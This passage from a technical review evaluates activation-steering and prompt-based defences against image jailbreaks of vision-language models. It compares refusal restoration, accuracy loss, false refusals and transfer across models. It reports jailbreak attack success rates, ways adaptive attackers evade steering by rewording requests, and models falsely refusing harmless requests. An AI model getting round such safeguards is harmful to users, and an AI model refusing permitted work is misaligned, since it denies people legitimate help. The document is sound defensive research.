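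The scoring program that Yin and colleagues used searches each answer for a marker such as "Answer: B", or otherwise takes the first A, B, C or D that stands alone, and ignores the rest. A reply that opens with "A man is holding" may therefore count as a choice of A. A refusal with no letter in it presumably counts as wrong, so accuracy would have fallen if the edits had made the models refuse many of these questions. The accuracy results therefore rule out widespread refusals on this test, but models rarely refuse questions about calligraphy or food anyway.

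### Free answers on MM-Vet

GPT-4 grades 218 open-ended answers, and the MM-Vet score is the average grade multiplied by 100, so one fully correct answer adds about half a point. Wei and colleagues tested five defences on three models.

| MM-Vet score | LLaVA-1.5-7B | ShareGPT4V-7B | InternVL-Chat-19B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 32.1 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| AdaShield (safety prompt) | 27.3 | 33.6 | 33.7 |
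| ECSO (caption replaces image) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.1 |
| CMRM | 15.3 | 26.5 | 16.7 |
| ShiftDC | 30.0 | 35.6 | 41.2 |
| JRS-Rem | 31.6 | 35.0 | 38.3 |

CMRM more than halved the scores of LLaVA and InternVL-Chat. LLaVA's loss of 16.8 points equals about 37 fully correct answers, far too many to be chance. CMRM also did poorly on yes-or-no and science questions in the same study. All of these results come from a rerun of CMRM that probably differed from the original method.

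The changes for ShiftDC (−2.1 to +1.7 points) and JRS-Rem are much smaller. If an edit changed a tenth of the grades by half a mark each, with gains and losses equally likely, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±2 points, so most of these differences could be noise. JRS-Rem also lost 0.5 points on Qwen2-VL-7B, 1.2 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.4 on Qwen3-VL-8B. Its score fell on five of the six models and rose on none, so a real loss of around half a point is plausible.

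Zou and colleagues found similarly small changes in MM-Vet scores when they tested ShiftDC themselves. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score went from 30.5 to 30.4, and the largest change among four models was a 1.2-point drop for Qwen-VL-7B. The two groups report very different effects of ShiftDC on the yes-or-no test MME, but similar effects on free answers. NullSteer and SafeSteer also kept MM-Vet scores within two points of the original.

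ECSO's three identical scores are suspicious. LLaVA wrote the captions for all three models, which would bring the scores closer together but would be unlikely to make them equal. Someone may have copied one result into the other columns.

MM-Vet scores also changed where closed-question scores did not. With JRS-Rem's threshold at 0.5, all three models matched their unedited MM-Vet scores, so random variation in GPT-4's grading probably doesn't explain the drops at lower thresholds. InternVL-Chat scored 0.7 points below its unedited MM-Vet score at 0.3 and 1.2 points below it at the standard threshold of 0.2, although its ScienceQA and MME scores were unchanged at 0.2. Either MM-Vet questions open the gate more often, or free answers reveal changes that don't alter a choice of letter. Wei and colleagues could find out by counting how often the gate opened on each test.

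The published comparisons give only total MM-Vet scores, from which readers can't tell what kind of damage an edit did. GPT-4 would presumably give a refusal the same zero as a wrong answer. MM-Vet covers recognition, reading text, knowledge, writing, spatial awareness and mathematics, and separate scores for each would help to distinguish lost visual detail from worse prose.

### ShiftDC's false-alarm test

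Zou and colleagues also checked whether ShiftDC makes models label harmless requests as harmful. They gave each model a request with its image and asked for a yes or no answer to the question "Is the Request harmful, unsafe and unethical?" Every request was harmless, so each "yes" was a false alarm. They tested four models on MME, MM-Vet and a sample of LLaVA's training data.

Seven of the 12 combinations showed no change. The others ranged from a fall of 0.4 percentage points (LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-Vet) to a rise of 1.6 points (ShareGPT4V-7B on MM-Vet), which is three or four questions out of 218. MiniGPT-4-7B's false alarms on MME, a larger test, rose by 0.7 points, or about 17 questions.

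This is good evidence that ShiftDC rarely changes how these models classify ordinary requests, but the test doesn't count refusals, and a model can call a request harmless and still refuse it. Zhao and colleagues found that pushing text-only models towards refusal needn't make them call harmless requests harmful, so an edit that caused many false refusals could still pass this test. The added question also changes the end of the prompt, where ShiftDC makes its edit, so the tested edit isn't quite the one an ordinary user would get.

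The requests were also easy, since few questions in these sets mention weapons, drugs or crime. The sample from LLaVA's training data came from the same collection as the harmless examples that Zou and colleagues used to compute the safety direction, so it is the least likely of the three to reveal a problem.

### Why a general push towards caution causes false refusals

Zou and colleagues explain false refusals with their AdaShield result, in which the written safety instruction moved both harmful and harmless requests towards the harmful side. This shift helps the model catch attacks but can also move a harmless request far enough that the model refuses it. They didn't check whether the requests that moved furthest were the ones the model refused, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

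ShiftDC should avoid much of this problem because it moves each request only back to where its captioned text version lies along the safety direction. If the model would answer the text version, it should usually answer the edited one too. But the defence could also bring back false refusals that the model makes on text. For example, a model might wrongly refuse a harmless text question containing the word "kill" but answer it when an image is added. Undoing the image's effect could then restore the refusal. JRS-Rem could do the same when its gate opens.

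ABL_POS is more like the written instruction, since it pushes every image prompt the same way and may overshoot the text-only activation. That is a good reason to expect some false refusals, though Yin and colleagues didn't test for them.

Steering a model towards refusal can make it refuse nearly every question if nothing limits the effect. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to edit activations so that a vision-language model would refuse questions outside a set of permitted subjects. Without protection for permitted questions, the model refused 95% of forbidden questions but also 97% of permitted ones. Training the network to leave permitted questions unchanged and adding a gate cut refusals of permitted questions to 0.5%, while refusals of forbidden ones stayed at 95%. This method adds refusal much more forcefully than an image defence should,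 so the 97% isn't a forecast for ABL_POS. It does show that measuring refusals only on the intended targets can miss a model's refusal of nearly all other questions.

Telling a model to ignore an image can also increase false refusals. Zhang and colleagues attached a blank image to harmless questions on sensitive subjects, with and without an instruction to ignore it. With gemini-2.5-flash, the blank image alone made almost no difference, but adding the instruction raised refusals from 15% to 47%. Yin and colleagues recommend a similar instruction for Qwen2.5-VL, partly because it hardly affected multiple-choice accuracy. Although Gemini is a different model, its result is a reason to count false refusals before relying on that recommendation.

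### False refusals have directions of their own

If the same internal direction controlled correct and false refusals, a defence that increased one would also increase the other. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, tested this in text-only models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models falsely refused harmless tasks with alarming content, such as analysing the sentiment of "How to kill a person?"

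They computed two directions at each layer:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful, refused}} - \mu_{\text{harmless, answered}}, \qquad v = \mu_{\text{harmless, refused}} - \mu_{\text{harmless, answered}}.$$

The first is the usual refusal direction, and the second is its counterpart for false refusals. At layer 17, the cosine between them was 0.41, so only about 17% of the squared length of one direction lies along the other. The false-refusal direction also varied with the task. In the middle layers, activations grouped mainly by task, and falsely refused requests sat close to answered requests for the same task instead of forming a separate group.

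Maskey and colleagues then removed the ordinary refusal direction from every token. False refusals fell from 55% to 25%, but correct refusals of harmful requests fell further, from 65% to 20%. A method that used separate directions for each task did better, eliminating false refusals and leaving correct refusals at 30%, though this was still less than half the original rate.

Because the two directions only partly overlap, an image defence can increase correct refusals without increasing false ones by as much. But moving an activation towards refusal along $r$ also moves it some way along $v$, so the model may refuse some harmless requests. Changing the strength of a single direction can't control the two effects separately. False refusals also vary with the task, so a defence might pass a test on describing pictures and still make the model refuse to translate a threatening sign.

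These inferences go beyond the experiment, which removed refusal from text models rather than adding it to models that take images. The main data set had only 48 false refusals, 28 from translation and 20 from sentiment analysis, so it is weak evidence about how the direction varies across tasks. Nobody has measured how far the image shift or the jailbreak direction overlaps with a false-refusal direction. This would take only a few dozen falsely refused image prompts.

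### A fuller test of harmless requests

A better test would start with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Some should pair alarming words with an ordinary picture, such as a question about how to kill the weeds shown in a photo of a garden, and others should pair ordinary words with an alarming picture, such as a request to describe a film scene with fake blood. *MOSSBench* (2024), a test of oversensitivity to harmless image requests, includes contrasting examples, which help show whether a model responds to actual danger or only to the appearance of it. It also treats perception, judgement of intent and judgement of safety as separate stages.

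The harmless set also needs pictures in the same styles as the attacks. Many attacks put text in the picture, so the test should include harmless requests presented the same way. Otherwise, an edit could appear to separate harmful from harmless requests when it responds only to the format.

Besides these requests, the model should write free descriptions of pictures with known details, such as colours, object counts and short text. Raters could check whether the edited model leaves out or invents details. They could also judge writing quality by comparing its answer with the unedited model's answer to the same prompt, without knowing which is which.

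Researchers should grade each answer as correct, wrong or refused, because a single accuracy score can't show whether a model stopped refusing and started guessing. They should also measure refusals of harmful requests in the same run, using the same rule to set the size of the edit. Yin and colleagues didn't do this.

Suresh and colleagues' work on unanswerable questions used controls that could serve as a model here. They compared their edit with edits using a random direction and a direction computed after shuffling the labels of the refused and answered examples. The shuffled direction is a stricter control than the random one because it comes from the same data but no longer captures the difference between refused and answered examples. They also asked for ordinary picture descriptions to check whether refusal had spread to harmless tasks.

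AI judges could do most of the scoring if people checked a sample. Yang and colleagues had both people and an AI judge count refusals. For a fine-tuned baseline on biology questions, the two refusal rates differed by at most 3 points on each of four models. Clear refusals of harmless questions may be easier to label than answers to attacks, on which Yin and colleagues' two scoring methods often disagreed.

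The test should be large enough to detect rare false refusals. If an edited model refuses none of 300 harmless requests, the true rate could still be about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take around 3,000 requests. In a widely used product, even a 0.1% rate could affect many users.

### The closest existing tests

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied all of this to direction removal in a vision-language model. *VSCBench* (2025) comes close in one respect, because it scores responses to both safe and unsafe image requests. It also tests internal activation revision, a defence that changes activations at chosen layers or attention heads, and reports that the revision improved the balance between too much and too little caution. But this defence doesn't remove the shift caused by an image.

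Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, come close in another respect. They gave three models 2,000 harmless questions from each of three picture tests and told them to decline whenever the answer was uncertain or not clearly visible. They then removed or added a direction computed from the difference between declined and answered questions. The results below are for Qwen3-VL-8B, which had declined none of the questions before the cautious instruction.

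| Test and edit | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-v2, no edit | 63% | 32% | 5% |
| Direction removed | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| Direction added | 51% | 45% | 4% |
| GQA, no edit | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| Direction removed | 63% | 5% | 32% |
| Direction added | 45% | 39% | 16% |
| POPE, no edit | 41% | 56% | 3% |
| Direction removed | 68% | 1% | 33% |
| Direction added | 34% | 65% | 1% |

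Gupta and Chakraborty conclude that the model still had the visual information needed to answer the questions it had refused. The VQA-v2 results support this, since correct answers rose by 18 points and wrong ones by 5. POPE asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Its correct answers rose by 27 points and wrong ones by about 30 (the published figures for that row add up to 102%), so the recovered answers were no better than guesses and don't support the conclusion.

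Adding the direction is closer to what an image defence does, because it pushes the model towards refusal. On VQA-v2 it raised the share of declined questions by 13 points and lowered correct answers by 12, so nearly all of the extra refusals replaced correct answers. But the model was already following a cautious instruction, and declining because something isn't visible differs from declining because a request seems dangerous, so an image defence could have a much smaller effect under ordinary instructions. Running ABL_POS, ShiftDC and JRS-Rem on *VSCBench* or *MOSSBench*, with the same settings used against attacks, would test this with little effort.

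## Choosing a method for a given model, and how far it carries over

To protect a particular model, a developer can choose among several edits or simply tell the model to ignore the image. Yin and colleagues compared five options on the same prompts: this instruction, their own ABL_POS, the directions they call "ShiftDC-like" and "CMRM-like" (which differ from the published methods), and a random edit. No option was best on every model. Their recommendations for each model rest partly on accuracy differences of one or two questions, so the refusal rates are a better guide.

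### The five-way comparison

Yin and colleagues call a method undominated, for a given model and layer, if no other method restores more refusals without lowering accuracy more. Several methods can be undominated at once, for instance when one restores the most refusals and another lowers accuracy the least. They measured accuracy on 98 questions about Chinese culture. The last column below shows what the same rule gives for their results on 190 English questions.

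| Method | Average gain in refusal (points) | Accuracy lost, Chinese / English (points) | Undominated, of 15 (Chinese) | Undominated, of 15 (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ignore the image" instruction | +26.7 | 1.4 / 0.0 | 9 | 10 |
| ShiftDC-like | +25.9 | 0.6 / 0.0 | 7 | 7 |
| ABL_POS | +21.9 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 7 | 4 |
| CMRM-like | +17.1 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Random edit | −1.0 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 2 | 2 |

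With the English questions, ABL_POS drops from seven places to four, losing all three of its places on Pixtral-12B, where the instruction restored more refusals and did not reduce English accuracy. Both question sets are too small to show which count is right.

In the count based on the Chinese questions, the random edit holds two places on Pixtral only because of chance gains in accuracy. At layer 20, the model refused fewer harmful prompts with this edit (10.4%) than with no defence (18.8%). A method can therefore gain or lose a place by luck on a handful of questions. ABL_POS lost its place on LLaVA-1.5-13B at layer 30 only because CMRM-like restored more refusals there, and CMRM-like's accuracy figures are suspiciously identical.

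If we count only which method restored the most refusals, the instruction leads in eight of the 15 combinations, ShiftDC-like in six and ABL_POS in one. ABL_POS's standing comes mostly from accuracy differences that are too small to trust.

Counting 15 combinations also gives the instruction too much weight. It doesn't act at any layer, so its three places on Qwen2.5-VL-7B are one result repeated with slightly different prompts. A developer would also choose the best layer for each edit, so comparisons at layers where an edit barely works are irrelevant to that choice.

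### Recommendations for each model

The next table gives refusal rates at the layer where ABL_POS worked best in this comparison. Each rate comes from 48 to 65 harmful prompts with jailbreak images. The last column lists the recommendations from Yin and colleagues.

| Refusal rate (%) | No defence | ABL_POS | ShiftDC-like | CMRM-like | Plain instruction | Emphatic instruction | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
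| LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 24 | 18.5 | 52.3 | 70.8 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 27.7 | ABL_POS or ShiftDC-like |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, layer 30 | 21.5 | 36.9 | 76.9 | 47.7 | 15.4 | 30.8 | ABL_POS or ShiftDC-like |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, layer 21 | 32.3 | 64.6 | 50.8 | 44.6 | 70.8 | 66.2 | Instruction |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, layer 22 | 20.8 | 43.8 | 89.6 | 52.1 | 33.3 | 47.9 | ShiftDC-like |
| Pixtral-12B, layer 20 | 18.8 | 79.2 | 50.0 | 77.1 | 20.8 | 81.2 | ABL_POS |

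The recommendation for Qwen2-VL-2B is the best supported. With ShiftDC-like, the model refused 43 of 48 prompts, compared with 23 with the emphatic instruction and 21 with ABL_POS.

On these data, ShiftDC-like is a better choice than ABL_POS for the LLaVA models, though it needs jailbreak images for calibration and ABL_POS doesn't. Yin and colleagues treat the two as tied because each was undominated in four of six combinations, but the methods differed widely at the late layers, where LLaVA-1.5-13B refused 50 of 65 prompts with ShiftDC-like and 24 with ABL_POS. Yin and colleagues also note that ABL_POS has the smaller worst-case accuracy loss on these models, but the difference is two of the 98 Chinese questions, and ShiftDC-like has the smaller worst-case loss on the English questions.

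ABL_POS gained about twice as much on LLaVA-1.5-7B at layer 24 in the main experiment as in this comparison. If the edits in the comparison were smaller than intended, the ranking might change with full-size edits.

Pixtral refused 39 of 48 prompts with the emphatic instruction and 38 with ABL_POS, so there is little basis for choosing between them. Yin and colleagues prefer ABL_POS for its accuracy, but neither method has a clear advantage there. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 46 of 65 prompts with the plain instruction and 42 with ABL_POS, a gap that could easily be chance. The instruction is still the sensible method to try first, since it needs no access to the model's activations.

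Yin and colleagues present this as advice for model families, but each recommendation except the one for LLaVA-1.5 is based on a single model. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that even closely related models can need different defences. The table gives attack success rates on HADES prompts in which only the picture conveys the harm.

| Attack success (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | ShareGPT4V-7B | InternVL-Chat-19B |
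|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.0 | 66.8 | 67.7 |
| AdaShield (safety prompt) | 35.2 | 11.6 | 20.5 |
| ECSO (caption replaces image) | 44.1 | 49.0 | 30.1 |
| ShiftDC | 60.4 | 47.3 | 57.4 |
| CMRM | 52.6 | 10.8 | 25.6 |
| JRS-Rem | 35.3 | 9.2 | 3.6 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B and ShareGPT4V-7B have the same type of image encoder and language model, and without a defence, attacks succeeded equally often on both. Yet CMRM was nearly the best method on ShareGPT4V and one of the worst on LLaVA. So a developer can't safely choose a defence based on the model's family and has to test the candidates on the model itself.

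JRS-Rem was best or within 0.1 points of the best on all three models, but Yin and colleagues didn't include it in their five-way comparison. It may well beat every option in that comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which both groups tested. The two groups' prompts and scoring differ too much to estimate the margin.

### Telling the model to ignore the image

The instruction's average gain in the comparison comes from the emphatic wording, which Yin and colleagues styled as a critical system message. The plain wording gained far less. The difference is largest on Pixtral, where refusal rates were 20.8% with the plain wording and 81.2% with the emphatic one at layer 20. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B the plain wording did at least as well, and on both LLaVA models it slightly reduced refusals.

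The wording also changes the ranking. With the plain version's refusal rates, the instruction would be undominated in five combinations instead of nine. One of those five is LLaVA-1.5-13B at layer 20, where the model refused fewer prompts with the instruction than without it.

It is unclear which wording Yin and colleagues used when they measured accuracy, but their accuracy tables use the refusal table's label for the plain version. If they tested only the plain version, nobody has measured how the emphatic wording affects accuracy on harmless questions, and the ranking combines the emphatic version's refusals with the plain version's accuracy.

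The models evidently didn't obey the instruction literally. With it, they answered 67% to 82% of the English questions correctly, close to their normal accuracy and far above their accuracy without the pictures. So the extra refusals may not come from ignoring the image. The instruction could make the models more suspicious of the request, or they could be apologising for being unable to use the picture, which a search for refusal keywords would count as a refusal. Yin and colleagues report AI-judge results for ABL_POS and the random edit but not for the instruction, so those results can't rule out the apology explanation.

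Other written instructions vary just as much. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, AdaShield matched JRS-Rem in the table above, but telling the model to ignore the image had little effect. With AdaShield, however, the model also lost much of its accuracy on science questions.

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* reports a more extreme case, in which a prompt told models to refuse dangerous or unethical requests and let them return placeholder coordinates when asked to locate something in a picture. On one test set, the prompt lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals of harmful location requests from 15.0% to 11.8%. On harmless questions from another set, it raised the model's false refusals from 0.0% to 43.7%. An instruction is easy to try, but each wording needs its own test on harmless requests.

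### Copying a direction to another model

Computing a direction takes some work, so it would help if one direction could be reused across many models. Yin and colleagues tested this with LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B, the only two models in their study that come from different families and have activations of the same length (5,120 numbers). They applied each model's ABL_POS direction to the other, using 20 harmful prompts at each of three layers.

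| Refusal rate (%) | Pixtral: no edit | Own direction | LLaVA's direction | LLaVA: no edit | Own direction | Pixtral's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | 30 | 90 | 15 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Layer 20 | 15 | 75 | 10 | 40 | 45 | 40 |
| Layer 30 | 15 | 70 | 0 | 40 | 55 | 40 |

LLaVA's direction restored no refusals on Pixtral and may have removed a few. Testing Pixtral's direction on LLaVA revealed little. LLaVA's own direction added only one to three refusals out of 20, so Pixtral's could not have done much worse. The cosines between the two models' directions ranged from 0.007 to 0.038, hardly more than we would expect from random vectors of the same dimension.

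Yin and colleagues conclude that the direction is specific to the architecture. Their result shows that a developer can't copy its numbers from one model to another, but not that the two models represent the effect of an image differently, because each model develops its own coordinates during training. Suppose one model represents an image's effect as (1, 0), and another has the same arrangement rotated by a quarter turn, so that the effect appears as (0, 1). The cosine between these vectors is zero, even though the two arrangements differ only by a rotation.

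Such a rotation can work in text-only models. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* fitted one between the activation spaces of models with quite different architectures, using both models' activations for the same prompts. The rotated refusal direction affected refusal in the receiving model much more than a random direction did. The rotation failed when the two models' activations came from mismatched prompts, which is good evidence that it matched something the models share.

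Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, used a more flexible map to carry a direction from a small model to a larger one of the same family. They gave the models only text and studied tool calls, in which a model asks software to do something, such as publish a text or change a setting. They ran both models on the same harmless inputs and fitted a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$h_{\text{large}} \approx W h_{\text{small}} + b.$$

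The direction in the larger model is then $W r$, scaled to length 1, where $r$ is the direction in the smaller one. The offset drops out because a direction has no starting point. Steering against the mapped direction cut unsafe tool calls by 7.7 points in Ministral-3-14B and by 35.2 points in Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama estimate depends heavily on the judge, ranging from 12 to 39 points across three AI judges. For Qwen3.5-27B, the researchers couldn't select a strength for reducing unsafe calls because the model made no relevant calls in the tuning data.

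Nobody appears to have tried either kind of map on an image shift. A map would save little work for ABL_POS, since fitting it also requires running the new model on many inputs. It might be more useful for JRS-Rem, which needs examples of harmful requests that the model answered. A well-trained model answers few such requests, so the examples could come from a weaker related model instead.

Even when a direction transfers well, its strength has to be chosen again for each model. Bonás and colleagues used the same rule to choose strengths for three small models, on a scale adjusted to each model's activations. The strength for reducing unsafe calls was 0.25 for Ministral-3-8B and 4 for Llama-3.1-8B. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that refusal directions from text also raise refusals of unsafe image requests in the same model, but that Gemma 3 tolerates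 less steering than the other models. Its safety had already begun to get worse at a strength of 2.

### New attacks and new kinds of harm

Within one model, directions carry over much better. Wei and colleagues computed the jailbreak direction for LLaVA-1.5-7B from each combination of three test sets and three kinds of picture. At layer 19, every pair of the nine directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. They then ran JRS-Rem with directions from different test sets.

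| Attack success (%) | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.9 | 81.4 | 49.8 |
| Direction from HADES | 12.4 | 11.7 | 21.9 |
| Direction from MM-SafetyBench | 13.2 | 10.1 | 20.5 |
| Direction from RedTeam2K | 13.6 | 10.8 | 20.2 |

The source of the calibration prompts hardly mattered, since the three directions gave results within 2 points of one another on each test set. RedTeam2K still had the highest attack success rate even with the direction computed from its own prompts, so better calibration data would probably not fix the remaining failures on that set.

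They also computed a separate direction for each of the five kinds of harm in HADES and tested it on the other four.

| Attack success (%) | No defence | Directions from the other four categories | Direction from all of HADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal harm | 76.7 | 3.8–6.4 | 4.0 |
| Financial harm | 90.7 | 19.8–25.4 | 23.3 |
| Privacy | 85.3 | 10.9–13.8 | 11.3 |
| Self-harm | 80.0 | 7.6–10.6 | 8.7 |
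| Violence | 92.0 | 13.0–15.2 | 14.0 |

A direction derived from prompts about animal cruelty worked almost as well against privacy violations as one derived from the whole test set. This is strong evidence that the jailbreak direction isn't tied to one subject. But the five categories share a format, and both experiments covered only LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Directions are harder to carry over between languages. Yin and colleagues warn that new languages, subjects or image styles may change the average image shift and require recalibration. In the text-only study by Bonás and colleagues, directions from one language reduced unsafe tool calls by Llama-3.1-8B by an average of 44 points in that language but only 20 points in the others. Directions from other languages had little effect in Hindi. An image defence calibrated in English could have the same weakness, so a developer who serves users in several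 languages should test the defence in each of them.

### What each method costs

| Method | Work for each new model | Extra work for each prompt | Needs access to activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Trying out wordings | Reading a few more words | No |
| ABL_POS | 50 to 97 requests that the model refuses as text, each run with and without a harmless image | One pass without the image, or none if the edit has a fixed size | Yes |
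| ShiftDC | 160 harmful and 160 harmless requests, with captions | One caption and one further pass | Yes |
| JRS-Rem | 50 harmful prompts that the model answered and 50 that it refused | Two passes | Yes |

The edits require no training, but a developer still has to choose layers and check the strength for each model, which can take longer than computing the direction. None of the papers on these three edits tests whether a direction still works after the developer updates the model, so recalibrating after every update would be prudent.

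ShiftDC is the slowest of the three edits because the model must write a caption before answering. Zou and colleagues found that it raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average response time from 0.34 to 0.60 seconds on MM-SafetyBench and from 0.40 to 0.65 seconds on MME.

Wei and colleagues consider the time added by JRS-Rem's two extra passes negligible, because generating an answer of 128 tokens or more takes most of the running time. That is reasonable for long answers. But for a one-word answer, most of the time goes to processing the prompt, which JRS-Rem does two more times, once with the image and once without. The total time could more than double.

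A harder limit is that these edits require access to the model's activations. A company can build an edit into its own model, and anyone can add one to an open model on their own computer. Customers who use a model through an ordinary API, which accepts prompts and returns text, can't make these edits. They can only add written instructions or replace the image with a caption. Outside researchers face the same barrier, so the published results cover only open models, and Wei and colleagues tested none larger than 19 billion parameters.

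### Attackers who adapt

Yin and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence, and leave stronger attackers to future work. When Wei and colleagues attacked JRS-Rem knowing fully how it works, attack success was at most 14% on 100 examples. *SteerProbe* (2026) found that several steering defences let through more harmful answers when the same requests came in a different form. Stronger steering reduced this weakness but made the models less useful. Including such reworded requests when building the defence gave a better balance.
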